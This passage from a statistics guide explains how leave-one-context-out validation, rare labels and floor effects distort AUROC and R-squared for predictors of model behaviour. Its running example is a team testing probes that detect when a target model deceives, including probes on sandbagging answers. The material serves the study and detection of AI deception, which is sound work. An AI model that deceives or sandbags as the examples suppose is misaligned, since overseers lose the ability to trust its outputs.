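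$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of positive-negative pairs in which both items come from the same context. In the four-context example, $\lambda$ is 0.23, the within-context AUROC is 0.5 and the between-context AUROC is 0.28. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) also notes that $\lambda$ is 0 when a dataset has only one attempt per problem. The pooled score then compares only attempts at different problems, so it can't show whether a predictor distinguishes good attempts from bad ones at the same problem.

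Even with many attempts per problem, pairs from the same context can have almost no weight in a pooled AUROC. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tests whether measures of a model's certainty separate correct from incorrect reasoning. On average, 99.05% of the pairs were answers to different questions. For one measure, the AUROC was 0.583 for answers to the same question and 0.801 for answers to different questions. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, so it barely reflected the weaker same-question result.

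Pooling can therefore push a score below the within-context score or well above it. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), predictors that read an AI agent's run to forecast failure had pooled AUROCs of 0.732 to 0.752. They scored only 0.498 to 0.542 at telling failed runs from successful ones within a task, because they had mostly learned which tasks were hard. Pooling can also change which of two methods looks better. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) compares this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are combined.

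Knowing which contexts are risky can be valuable. If a company will rank conversations from every setting in one queue for human review, the pooled score is closer to what it needs. But under leave-one-context-out, the pooled forecasts come from predictors with different training averages. A frozen predictor avoids this problem, so differences in training averages can't push its score below chance. Those differences also can't explain Zhang and Li's negative correlation in programming, because one predictor made all of those forecasts.

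Scoring within each context removes the artefact from leave-one-context-out, because every comparison uses forecasts from the same predictor. Parker and colleagues recommend the equivalent for ordinary folds: compute an AUROC in each fold, then average them. In their simulations on random data, pooled AUROCs fell below 0.3 with ten folds, while the averaged ones stayed at 0.5. The drawback is that the AUROC is very uncertain in a context with only three deceptive items, and can't be computed if there are none.

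Within-context scoring does not help if the team forecasts each item from the other items in the same context. Suppose a model attempts one problem $k$ times and succeeds $S$ times, and the forecast for each attempt is the success rate of the others. A successful attempt gets $(S-1)/(k-1)$ and a failed one gets $S/(k-1)$, so every failure ranks above every success and the within-problem AUROC is 0. This can also affect a pooled score. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* reports a median AUROC of 0.954 when forecasting each run from its task's overall failure rate, but 0.855 when forecasting it from the task's other runs. Part of that gap arises because the overall rate includes the run's own outcome.

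### Negative R-squared

R-squared has no chance level of 0.5, but leave-one-out shifts it too. Take the dullest predictor, which forecasts the training average. Its error on item $i$ is

$$y_i - \bar{y}_{-i} = \frac{n}{n-1}\,(y_i - \bar{y})$$

Each error is thus $n/(n-1)$ times as large as the error from forecasting the overall average. Squaring and adding the errors gives

$$R^2 = 1 - \left(\frac{n}{n-1}\right)^2$$

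Forecasting each context's base rate as the mean of the others gives an R-squared of −0.78 for $n = 4$ contexts, −0.23 for $n = 10$ and −0.02 for $n = 100$. A team that forecasts the base rates of ten contexts by leaving each out in turn should therefore compare its R-squared with −0.23 instead of 0. The correlation between the mean forecast and the outcome stays at −1 however large $n$ is.

R-squared can be much more negative for a different reason. *Figuring Out Figure 1* (Simmons, 2026), a post on the statistics blog Data Colada, investigated a published chart of results from 15 psychology labs. Each lab had randomly assigned people to one of two conditions and asked for a rating from 1 to 9, and the model predicted the rating from the condition alone. The median R-squared was 0.051 on the data used for fitting and −0.128 under ten-fold cross-validation. The published explanation was overfitting,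 which puzzled Simmons because a model with one yes/no predictor can hardly overfit.

The lab with the lowest score, −0.88, had 113 participants, and one of its ten folds had an R-squared of −8.077. The model for that fold was almost the same as the model for another fold, which scored 0.019. But the 11 people in the low-scoring fold had all given ratings of 7 or more, and most had answered 9. Their average was 8.73, compared with 6.91 in the training data. R-squared compares the model's predictions with the average of the test fold itself, which nobody could know in advance. When the ratings hardly vary, it is nearly impossible to predict them better than that average does.

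Removing the 11 people from the training data explains only a little of the 1.82 gap between their average rating and the training average. From the figures in the post, the average of all 113 ratings is about 7.09, so removing them lowered the training average by about 0.18. Most of the gap existed because a small fold happened to contain unusually high ratings.

Simmons then changed the number of folds from ten to three. This gave the model less training data but larger test folds, and the lab's R-squared rose from −0.88 to 0.027. Pooling the predictions across the ten folds, instead of averaging ten separate values, raised the lowest score among the 15 labs to −0.151 and the median to −0.031. In 13 of the 15 labs, the typical squared error was slightly smaller on new people than on the people used for fitting, so the model showed no sign of serious overfitting.

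Averaging over folds thus protects AUROC but can badly distort R-squared. When R-squared is computed separately in each context, it will be very low wherever the behaviour rates hardly vary, as happens when labels stay near zero. The score also depends on how the software defines R-squared. Simmons notes that a popular R package squares the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, so even a reversed forecast gets a positive score.

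### Rebalancing and leaving out pairs

Austin and colleagues correct the artefact by also removing, in each round, a random training item with the opposite label to the held-out one. Every training set then has the same mix of labels, and the dummy predictor scores 0.5. When labels are rates or amounts, an exact match may not exist, so the method removes the item that brings the training average closest to the overall average without passing it. This reduces the bias but doesn't always eliminate it.

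For whole contexts, a method by Parker and colleagues is easier to apply. It finds the smallest number of positives and of negatives in any round's training set, then randomly removes items until every round has those numbers. In the four-context example, each round would keep 60 deceptive and 210 honest items out of 300, losing a tenth of its training data. The predictor with no information would then forecast 0.22 for every context, and its pooled AUROC would be 0.5.

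Balancing the labels may not be enough, however. Parker and colleagues point out that a class may contain hidden subgroups, which can also be unevenly divided between training and test data. Leaving out a whole context always divides them unevenly, because training then includes no examples of that context's kind of deception.

Rescaling each round's forecasts afterwards, relative to that round's training forecasts, is riskier. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) report in the preprint of their paper that this worked for logistic regression, but that on random data it raised a nearest-neighbour method's AUROC above 0.5, and above 0.8 when one class was rare.

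Leave-pair-out avoids comparing forecasts from different predictors. Researchers hold out one positive and one negative item, fit on the rest, and check whether the positive gets the higher forecast. They repeat this for every positive-negative pair, and the AUROC is the share of pairs ranked correctly. *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets* compared methods on two clinical datasets and found leave-one-out biased and leave-pair-out unbiased. Simulations by Montoya Perez and colleagues and by Geroldinger and colleagues also favour leave-pair-out.

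Leave-pair-out requires many more fits than leave-one-out. With 50 positives among 100 items, it requires 2,500 fits rather than 100, and with 1,000 items, half of them deceptive, it would require 250,000. It also gives no overall ranking of the items, which researchers need to draw the ROC curve. Montoya Perez and colleagues obtain a ranking by holding out every pair, including pairs from the same class, and counting how often each item scores higher than the other item in its pair.

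The deception team can hold out two contexts at a time and compare their items using one probe fitted on the others. Holding out only two items would not test the probe on new contexts, because other items from the same contexts would stay in the training data. Ten contexts make 45 pairs, so holding out each pair takes 45 fits instead of ten, each on eight contexts instead of nine.

Parker and colleagues also suggest checking any of these methods by shuffling the labels, rerunning the whole test many times and seeing whether the average score is at chance. When the test leaves out contexts, a team should shuffle the labels within each context, because shuffling them across the corpus would even out the base rates between contexts and hide the problem.

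### Errors in either direction

The artefact usually lowers a pooled score, while the signal that contexts in one corpus share raises it. The calculation below shows how the two can combine. It uses the same four contexts and assumes that the features carry no information about which context has the higher base rate. It also assumes that each probe outputs log-odds that are normally distributed within each class, and that its constant matches the training base rate. The three invented probes all have an AUROC of 0.56 within the contexts of a separate corpus, but they differ in how much they gain from signals specific to their own corpus.

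| Gain from corpus-specific signal | Separate corpus | Leave-one-context-out, within contexts | Leave-one-context-out, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Small | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| None | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

The pooled score is far too high for the first probe. It is below chance for the last, although that probe ranks items correctly more often than not in every context. The two errors nearly cancel for the middle probe, so its pooled score is about right by accident. Pooling lowers the weakest probe's score by 0.14 and the strongest's by only 0.03, in line with Parker and colleagues' finding that the bias grows as the signal weakens. Scoring within contexts removes the downward error but leaves the upward one, so a team that switches to it may see its score rise further above what the probe would achieve on someone else's scenarios.

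## How do labels stuck near zero make a good predictor look wrong?

A predictor can also score at or below chance because the behaviour almost never occurs. If the target model deceives in 0%, 1% or 2% of runs in most contexts, the labels are so close to their lowest possible value that they can't show real differences between contexts. Statisticians call this a floor effect. It can make a score erratic, cap it or reverse its sign, depending on the kind of label and score.

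Low rates are normal in models that nobody has trained to misbehave. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) fine-tunes models on many datasets and checks which ones bring out a given behaviour. Before fine-tuning, the small model Qwen3-1.7B had an average judge score below 0.06 on all but one of the behaviours, and exactly zero on two.

A measured rate of zero doesn't prove the behaviour never happens. If a model deceives in none of 100 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as 3%. The usual error bars don't show this uncertainty. The paper resamples the untuned model's responses to get a 95% interval, and counts a dataset as bringing out a behaviour only if the fine-tuned model scores above the upper end. When every response scores zero, every resample does too, so the interval has no width and a single stray nonzero response from the fine-tuned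 model would be enough for the dataset to count. A later stage of the pipeline guards against this by also requiring at least three responses with a nonzero score.

### Few positives

For yes/no labels, the main problem is chance. With $m$ positives and $n$ negatives, the AUROC of a useless predictor varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12mn}}$$

With 3 positives and 97 negatives, this is 0.17. A useless predictor would then often score 0.33 or 0.67.

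| Positives | Standard deviation, 100 items in all | Standard deviation, 10,000 items in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.292 | 0.289 |
| 3 | 0.170 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.097 | 0.091 |
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.041 |

When positives are scarce, adding negatives hardly makes AUROC more reliable. AUROC is the average position of the positives among the negatives, and an average of only three positions is unreliable however many negatives there are. If only one of 100 items is positive, a useless predictor is equally likely to rank it anywhere, so every possible AUROC from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

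Even a good predictor can score below chance when a context has very few deceptive items. Suppose a probe has a true AUROC of 0.75, and its scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes. In a context with one deceptive item and many honest ones, its measured AUROC will fall below 0.5 about one time in six.

Rare positives don't in themselves lower AUROC. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) points out that when violence becomes rarer, the AUROC of a tool for assessing people's risk of it stays the same, although the tool's warnings become much less reliable. At an AUROC of 0.70, about 70% of warnings are correct if half the people go on to be violent, but only about 10% are if 3% do. Having few positives therefore makes the measured AUROC vary more around the same average.

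The wide range matters most when a team looks at contexts one by one. In ten contexts with 3 positives and 97 negatives each, a useless predictor has about an even chance of scoring 0.25 or lower in at least one. The average over the ten varies much less, with a standard deviation of 0.054. These figures assume independent items. If the three deceptive items in a context are rewordings of one prompt, they provide little more information than a single positive.

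### Labels that hardly vary

When the label is a rate for each context, researchers usually score the predictor by rank correlation. If the target model never deceives in any context, the correlation is undefined, because calculating it means dividing by the spread of the labels, which is zero. Software typically returns an error or a missing value. If a team leaves out these missing values, its average covers only the groups of contexts where the behaviour varied. Replacing them with zeros counts the predictor as having failed to rank contexts whose rates were all the same.

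If some labels differ and the rest are tied at zero, the correlation exists but can't reach 1. When $t$ of $N$ contexts are tied and the forecasts have no ties, the highest possible rank correlation is

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{t^3 - t}{N^3 - N}}$$

With ten contexts, the maximum Spearman correlation is 0.94 if five labels are at zero, 0.70 if eight are, and 0.52 if nine are. A forecaster that ranks the true rates perfectly can therefore score only 0.52. This cap lowers good scores towards zero but doesn't make them negative.

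Sampling noise lowers the score further. If three contexts have true deception rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, and we run the target model 20 times in each, there is about a 50% chance that none of the 60 runs will be deceptive. When one context gets a nonzero label, it may not be the one with the highest true rate.

Forecasts can bunch up at the end of a scale too. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) has language models rate their own confidence, ability and other qualities from 1 to 10, and uses these ratings to predict whether their answers are right. Many ratings are at the top of the scale. For most of the qualities, AUROC tended to be higher on tasks where the ratings varied more, with rank correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5. AUROC counts tied forecasts as half, so bunched ratings move the score towards 0.5 but can't explain a score well below it.

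### Reductions with no room to show

The sign can reverse when the label is a change in a rate. Suppose the deception team adds a warning to the prompt and wants to predict how many percentage points the warning will take off the deception rate in each of six contexts. The predictor is perfect in that the rate falls by exactly the forecast amount wherever the target model deceives often enough for a drop that large.

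| Context | Rate without warning | Forecast reduction | Rate with warning | Observed reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10 | 50% | 10 |
| B | 50% | 15 | 35% | 15 |
| C | 40% | 20 | 20% | 20 |
| D | 5% | 30 | 0% | 5 |
| E | 2% | 35 | 0% | 2 |
| F | 0% | 40 | 0% | 0 |

In contexts D, E and F, the warning is strong enough to remove 30 points or more, but there are at most 5 points to remove. The largest forecasts therefore go with the smallest observed reductions. The squared rank differences add up to 62, so the rank correlation is

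$$1 - \frac{6 \cdot 62}{6 \cdot 35} = -0.77$$

A random order of six contexts gives a correlation this low only about one time in twenty, so a significance test might well support the wrong conclusion that the predictor ranks the contexts in reverse order.

The reversal depends on the forecasts being related to the baselines. In this example, the warning is strongest where the model rarely deceives anyway, which could happen if the same caution makes a model both honest and responsive to warnings. If the forecasts were unrelated to the baselines, the floor would mostly add noise and pull the correlation towards zero.

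Dropping D, E and F removes the misleading result and leaves three contexts in the correct order, with a correlation of 1. But a random order of three contexts is correct one time in six, so the team has almost no evidence either way.

The team could instead cap each forecast at the context's baseline, since a rate of 5% can't fall by 30 points. This also gives a correlation of 1, and it is the right approach if the team claims to forecast what will be observed rather than how strong the warning is. However, the baselines can then account for much of the correlation. If a predictor forecasts a 100-point reduction everywhere, capping replaces every forecast with the context's baseline, and the predictor scores +0.77 on these contexts without using any information about the warning. A capped predictor therefore has to score higher than the baseline rates do on their own.

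### Floors that depend on where one measures

A floor or ceiling may reflect the conditions a researcher chose rather than the model. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) provides an example. In activation steering, researchers add a fixed direction to a model's activations while it writes, to make a behaviour more or less common, and the size of the addition is called the dose. Pinto asks whether steering that works in a single-turn chat works equally well when the same model acts as an agent with tools.

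An earlier study by Pinto divided the effect in the agent by the effect in chat, at one dose per model. Three model families gave no usable ratio because a response was already at its floor or ceiling. The new study tested a range of doses in both settings and produced a usable ratio for every pairing of model and behaviour, though not at every dose (34 of the 48 combinations of model, behaviour and dose gave one). Pinto had preregistered the opposite prediction, and now attributes the missing ratios to the choice of doses.

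Even when the ratio is defined, it may reflect the dose more than the model. In all five cases the study scored, the ratio was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others. In one case it ranged from 10.05 to 0.84. A researcher who tested only one dose could have concluded either that the agent setting greatly amplified the steering or that it weakened it, depending on the dose.

In another case, the sign of the result depended on how the dose was estimated. Pinto estimates the dose that produces half the full effect in each setting, then subtracts the chat value from the agent value. For one behaviour in OLMo-2-7B, this difference was +20.4 when the doses came from a fitted curve, and −3.6 when they were the doses at which the measured effect first crossed one half.

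The disagreement arose because the model had stopped producing coherent text. In the agent setting, the measured effect was 0.995 at dose 30 and about zero at dose 43, where only 2 of 200 outputs were coherent. The curve was fitted as if this collapse were a loss of effect, which put its midpoint at dose 37, a dose nobody had tested. The fitting code worsened the error by giving the most weight to the dose 43 point, because the spread of its two coherent outputs could not be estimated. Pinto excludes the case and doesn't accept −3.6 as the corrected answer either.

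A similar problem could affect the deception team. If a strong intervention makes the target model write gibberish, a judge will probably find no deception in it. The label would then be zero, just as it would if the model had become honest, so the team needs to record separately whether each output is coherent.

Floors and ceilings do not explain every failure in Pinto's study. One predictor of the shift had ranked the first four models perfectly, which a random order would do one time in 24, and then five models, which a random order would do one time in 120. Pinto then registered a forecast that the shift would be positive for a new model, Gemma-3-12B. The measured shift was −886, with a 95% interval of −945 to −806. The size means little by itself because the dose scale is much longer for this model, but the sign was wrong and the measurement passed the study's validity checks.

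Pinto also shows that a lack of variation can make a predictor look better than it is. In a comparison of several forecasters on four model families, all the shifts were negative, so a rule that always answered "negative" got every sign right. The comparison excluded the one model with a clearly positive shift because its predictive feature was indistinguishable from noise. The study has a single author, and an automated research loop ran the experiments, so its findings need independent replication.

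### The same problem at a ceiling

A behaviour that nearly always occurs causes the same difficulty as one that almost never does. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, studied 499 runs in which an agent had to find the files relevant to a reported software problem. It succeeded in 93.99% of them and failed in 30. They fitted a logistic regression on seven features known before the run, such as the length of the report and the size of the repository (the project's code). They tested it by leaving out one of the 12 repositories at a time, got an AUROC of 0.481, and concluded that it did no better than chance.

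With 30 failures and 469 successes, a useless predictor's AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.054. The score of 0.481 is therefore well within the range of chance and gives no reason to think the predictor works backwards. It is still evidence against the predictor being useful, because it is about two standard deviations below 0.60, the minimum AUROC the researchers set in advance.

The failures are also unevenly distributed. Six repositories have none, so no AUROC can be calculated within them, and half of all failures are in one repository, Django. If the researchers pooled the forecasts from all 12 rounds, as seems likely, changes in the training failure rate between rounds also lowered the score. Based on the reported success rates, a predictor that ignored the features and always forecast the training failure rate would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.39. The fitted predictor's forecasts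 probably varied by more than the training rate did, which would reduce this effect. The predictor could still have a slight ability to rank the runs despite its AUROC of 0.481.

Other scores can look good when almost every run succeeds. The predictor's calibration error, the average gap between forecast and observed success rates, was only 0.015. He and colleagues warn that this is not reassuring, because a predictor that forecasts about 94% for every run is nearly calibrated. The predictor's Brier score was 0.058, slightly worse than the score of about 0.056 that a constant forecast of 94% would have received.

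A finer label can give outcomes some room to vary. In another part of the study, which replayed runs from intermediate points, He and colleagues replaced success or failure with recall, the share of the relevant files that the agent found. An intervention could change the outcome in 98.6% of tasks under recall, compared with 73.2% under the yes/no label. Even with recall, all eight replays still gave the same result in half of the replayed segments.

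The researchers also found that a handful of events can easily produce an apparent pattern. In an early analysis, steps at which the agent's next action was hard to predict seemed much more likely to have a significant effect on the outcome. At the usual significance threshold, there were only 8 significant effects, and their rate was 3.36 times as high at the hard-to-predict steps. Relaxing the threshold raised the number of effects to 24 and lowered the ratio to 1.71. When the researchers used the size of each effect instead of a yes/no threshold, the relationship disappeared.

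### Separate runs for the baseline and the change

A team that drops contexts at the floor has to estimate their baselines first, and using the same runs to measure the reduction introduces a new error. If a context's baseline runs happen to show more deception than is typical for it, the context will look safely above the floor and its measured reduction will be too large, because both figures are calculated from those runs.

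The error can be large. Suppose a warning does nothing, the true deception rate is the same in every context, and the team makes equally many runs with and without the warning. The observed baseline and reduction will have an expected correlation of about 0.71, only because both contain the baseline's sampling error. A predictor that uses the measured baseline as a feature would seem to forecast the effect of a warning that has no effect.

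Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, avoid this by estimating the baseline and the change from separate runs. They put meaningless text in front of benchmark questions and measured how much a model's accuracy on each question changed, to test whether the text had a larger effect on questions where the model was already unsure. They measured uncertainty as $s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the model's accuracy on the question without the added text. This value is highest when the model is right half the time.

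For GPT-5.4 on 1,690 questions, the rank correlation between uncertainty and the squared change was 0.66 when both were computed from all runs. Much of this correlation came from noise. Accuracy estimates vary more for a question the model gets right half the time than for one it always gets right, so the squared change tends to be larger for the first question even if the text has no effect.

The researchers then divided the 20 runs without the text into three groups, $F$, $B_1$ and $B_2$, and the 20 runs with it into two, $C_1$ and $C_2$. They estimated uncertainty from $F$ alone and made two separate estimates of the change:

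$$d_1 = \bar{C}_1 - \bar{B}_1, \qquad d_2 = \bar{C}_2 - \bar{B}_2$$

The bars mean average accuracy within a group. The errors in $d_1$ and $d_2$ are independent, so the product $d_1 d_2$ equals the true squared change on average. Squaring a single estimate would add noise. With this method, the correlation fell from 0.66 to 0.21.

The same idea works for choosing cases. Zhang and colleagues report how much accuracy falls on the 10% of questions that the text harms most. For GPT-5.5 on one benchmark, the fall was 20.6 points when they used the same runs to choose the questions and measure the fall, but 12.0 points when they chose with half the runs and measured with the other half. The deception team can use one set of baseline runs to decide which contexts are above the floor and another to measure the reduction in those contexts.

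Separate runs do nothing to widen the room for change, which is small whenever a rate is near 0 or 1. For small changes, the same shift $\eta$ in log-odds changes a probability $s$ by about $\eta\, s(1-s)$. A shift that moves a rate of 50% by 5 points would move a rate of 2% by only about 0.4. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis in log-odds, using

$$g = \log\frac{k + \tfrac12}{n - k + \tfrac12}$$

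for $k$ correct answers in $n$ runs. The correlation was again 0.21, so compression of the probability scale alone doesn't account for it.

Log-odds can't recover information that the runs don't contain. A context with no deception in 20 runs gets a value of −3.7 whether its true rate is 2% or zero. If there is still no deception after the warning, the estimated change is zero in both cases. Zhang and colleagues make a related point about GPT-4.1, which seemed very stable on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions. It answered only 3.8% correctly without the added text, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

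Splitting the runs also leaves fewer for each estimate, which makes the estimates noisier and lowers the correlation that even a perfect relationship could reach. The researchers put this limit at about 0.43, so their correlation of 0.21 is about half the limit. A team with 20 runs per context and a deception rate of 2% can expect fewer than one deceptive run per context, which is too few for any way of splitting the runs to help.

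### How to investigate a below-chance score

Fold arithmetic, floored labels and a real reversal can all put a score below chance, but they respond differently to further tests.

| Cause | Scored within contexts | After shuffling labels | Measured again where the behaviour is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few positives | Still erratic | Scores spread widely around chance | Settles near its true value |
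| Fold arithmetic | No longer pushed down | Pooled scores centre below chance | Can persist while scores are pooled |
| Floored change labels | Not possible with one label per context | Scores centre on chance, so nothing looks wrong | Correct order returns |
| Real reversal | Stays below chance | Scores centre on chance, with the real one far below | Stays below chance |

The easiest check is to count the positives in each context, or the negatives if the behaviour nearly always occurs. An AUROC of 0.35 needs about 15 positives to be two standard deviations below chance, even with plenty of negatives. If the target model deceives in 3% of items, getting 15 positives takes about 500 items. The deception probes that ranked sandbagging answers in reverse pass this check easily, since that dataset has 420 deceptive answers. For change labels, the check is to compare each baseline with the forecast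 reduction, because the label can't show whether the forecast was right if the forecast reduction is larger than the baseline.

Next, the team scores the predictor within each context, which removes the effect of different training averages. A score that stays below 0.5 may not mean the predictor is wrong if someone chose the comparisons by their outcome. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) tests predictors of whether coding agents will fail. Comparing runs on the same software issue, the predictors had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.61, while knowing only which model made each run gave 0.72. The predictors scored 0.68 to 0.69 on pairs where the stronger model won, but only 0.42 on "upsets", where the weaker model succeeded and the stronger one failed. They had largely learned which models were strong, and by definition that knowledge gives the wrong prediction for an upset.

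Shuffling the labels then shows what the whole test produces when there is nothing to predict. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) uses this method to check whether surface features of a problem predict which data a language model rejects. It shuffles the labels 10,000 times, runs a cross-validation each time, and calculates

$$P = \frac{1 + r}{10{,}001}$$

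where $r$ is the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one. For a below-chance score, $r$ counts those at least as low. If the team shuffles within contexts, as before, the average shuffled score reveals any fold arithmetic, and the spread shows how much chance alone can do.

One of the paper's twelve classifiers had an AUROC of 0.72 and a $P$ of 0.0089, but correcting for the other tests raised $P$ to 0.11. A team that looks through ten contexts for the worst one needs a similar correction. With a single positive among 100 items, the labels can be assigned in only 100 distinct ways, so even an AUROC of 0 can't give a true $P$ below 0.01.

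A shuffle test can't reveal that change labels are stuck near zero. In the six-context example, the forecasts really are negatively related to the observed reductions, and the test would confirm this. The team has to measure again where the behaviour occurs, for instance by strengthening the temptation until the target model, without the warning, deceives in perhaps half the runs. However, a stronger temptation may produce a different kind of deception. For yes/no labels, the team can instead leave the temptation unchanged, generate many more items, and keep all the deceptive ones along with a random sample of the honest ones. This doesn't bias AUROC, because AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate.

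A second measure of the same behaviour can also help. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a stage of training at which small language models choose the wrong one of two names more often than not. At the lowest point, three models were right in 29% to 36% of cases. The paper also ranked both names among all the words and word pieces the models could have produced. The wrong name had the better median rank in every model. In the smallest, for example, it ranked 7th and the right name 13th. The reversal was real and didn't depend on the two-way choice or on the scale of the scores.

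The last step is to repeat the test on fresh data, keeping the predictor, contexts and scoring rule fixed. A team usually investigates a context because its score was unusually low, and if that was due to random variation, the score should rise on new items from the same context. If the score stays below chance with enough positives, the reversal is real for that context. Changing the predictor's sign then creates a new predictor, which needs its own test on a corpus not used in that decision.

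## When is leaving out one context a fair test, and how is a disjoint one built?

Some predictors don't need to work on a corpus from elsewhere. Suppose the deception team's employer wants the probe only to choose which of the team's future scenarios are worth running in full. The templates and the judge will stay the same, so leaving out one context measures what the employer wants to know.

### The case for leaving out one context

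Medical researchers often validate predictors by leaving out one hospital, practice or study at a time. A reporting guideline, *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, describes a project that predicted heart failure from the records of 871,687 people at 225 general practices in England. Another English practice would probably resemble those 225 about as much as they resemble each other, so leaving out practices is a fair test of how well the predictor would work at a new one.

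Leaving out one context at a time also makes full use of scarce data. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* recommends it over setting some centres aside once, because every centre then contributes to both the final predictor and the test. With only ten scenarios, testing on all of them makes the average noticeably more precise. If a probe's AUROC varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.08, ten test scenarios give a 95% interval of about ±0.06 around the average, while five give about ±0.10.

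A stricter split can make a predictor look worse than it is. Ecologists have argued about this for predictors that they fit to field measurements and use to draw maps. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, simulated forest biomass in part of the Amazon basin, so they knew the true error everywhere. When the measuring sites lay at random across the area, random folds estimated the error well, but holding out whole blocks of land greatly overstated it. Holding out blocks tested the predictor on places far from any training site, and few places on the map were that far away. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend folds that are as far from the training data as the places where the predictor will be used.

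A good predictor can also score badly on a separate corpus because the corpus was labelled differently. Suppose a probe ranks every real deception above every honest answer, but half the answers labelled deceptive in another team's corpus are only evasive, and the probe scores those like honest ones. Its AUROC on that corpus is 0.75, the average of 1 for the real deceptions and 0.5 for the evasions.

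Base rates can also differ widely between datasets. *Beyond the Fold* (2026) compares five datasets of facial movements, and a raised upper lip has a base rate of 59% in one and 1% in another. A decision threshold that works well on the former could produce almost only false alarms on the latter.

### The case for a separate corpus

Published claims usually extend to other people's scenarios. Leave-one-context-out gives too high a score for those scenarios because the score includes corpus-specific signal. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies*, a review of predictors of heart disease, likewise warns that leaving out centres in turn doesn't guarantee success in care settings missing from the data. Linnenbrink and colleagues also found, in mapping, that even block folds overstated their predictor's accuracy when they applied it to a region without any measuring sites.

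Testing on one separate corpus is still weak support for a broad claim. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned language models to judge how one sentence relates logically to another, then tested them on seven other datasets for the same task. One 30-billion-parameter model scored 86.0% on one of these datasets and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. They also used each model's accuracy on familiar data to set an expected score on the new datasets, and checked whether a model that beat this expectation on one new dataset also beat it on others. The correlation was positive for some pairs of datasets and negative for others, and for a given pair it could change sign from one model to the next.

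*Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* reports a similar problem in medicine, where the result of testing a model on one outside study can depend heavily on which study the researchers pick. It recommends leaving out each study in turn. For behaviour predictors, the equivalent is leaving out each corpus in turn.

Medical statisticians call a predictor reproducible if it works on people very like those it was fitted on, and transportable if it works on related but different people, as *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* explains. Leaving out one context can support a claim of reproducibility, but a claim of transportability needs separate corpora, preferably several. Linnenbrink and colleagues point out that only a random sample from the area of use gives an unbiased estimate.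 A claim about everyday use of a chat model therefore needs a random sample of real conversations, which no collection of invented scenarios can replace.

### Why the two scores differ

Suppose the probe's AUROC is 0.78 when the team leaves out each of its own ten scenarios in turn, and 0.56 on another team's corpus. The probe may have relied on cues that exist only in its own corpus, or the other team may have labelled deception differently. The ten scenarios may have been too few or too similar for the probe to learn much about deception in general. The other team's items may also be harder for any probe to predict. If the team uses accuracy or the Brier score instead of AUROC, the gap also grows when all the forecasts shift up or down.

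Leave-one-context-out inside the second corpus is the most useful extra test. Call the team's corpus $E$ and the other one $D$. Let $A_{EE}$ and $A_{DD}$ be the leave-one-context-out scores inside each, and $A_{ED}$ the score of a probe fitted on $E$ and tested on $D$. Then

$$A_{EE} - A_{ED} = (A_{EE} - A_{DD}) + (A_{DD} - A_{ED})$$

The first bracket compares how well a probe fitted on each corpus predicts that same corpus. The second compares two probes on the same items, so harder items can't explain the difference. If $A_{DD}$ is 0.74, the gap of 0.22 splits into 0.04 and 0.18, and most of it comes from having fitted the probe on a different corpus.

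*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for models that meet new conditions, makes the same argument for a fixed test set. One of its tasks is to find wheat heads in photographs, with training images from Europe and test images from North America. Wheat may grow more densely in one region, which makes the heads harder to tell apart. The researchers therefore trained a second model on a mixture that included some images from the test regions, and scored both models on those regions. The second model reached 63.3% accuracy, against 49.6% for the first, so most of the difficulty came from the training data.

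The same comparison can also show that the fitting data did not cause a poor result. *WILDS* describes models that predict whether a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. They performed much worse for some racial groups and locations, and training on only those groups or locations did not help. *WILDS* suggests that the data for those groups and locations may be noisier.

For deception probes, *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* provides part of this comparison. Its probe fitted on role-playing lies had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging. A probe fitted and cross-validated on the sandbagging data reached 0.869, using only 100 directions derived from the activations. The activations therefore had enough information to separate the classes, but the first probe had learned the wrong direction. However, a probe fitted on sandbagging data can use cues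 specific to that dataset, so a general deception detector might not reach 0.869.

### Separating the causes

Each comparison should change one thing at a time. Korkmaz (2026), in *bioLeak*, shows why, using gene activity in 2,015 ovarian cancer samples from 14 studies to predict survival. Korkmaz went from a careful analysis, with an AUROC of 0.610, to a careless one in three steps. Dropping a crude method of feature selection raised the AUROC to 0.682, switching from held-out studies to random folds raised it to 0.717, and adding features that contained information about the outcome raised it to 0.810. The first step accounted for more than a third of the total increase but had nothing to do with leakage. Korkmaz notes that each step's share depends on the order of the changes.

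To measure how much of the gap comes from labelling, the team can relabel the other team's responses with its own rule and score the same forecasts again. Nothing else changes, so any difference in the score comes from the labels. If the AUROC rises from 0.56 to 0.70, the labelling rule accounts for 0.14 of the gap.

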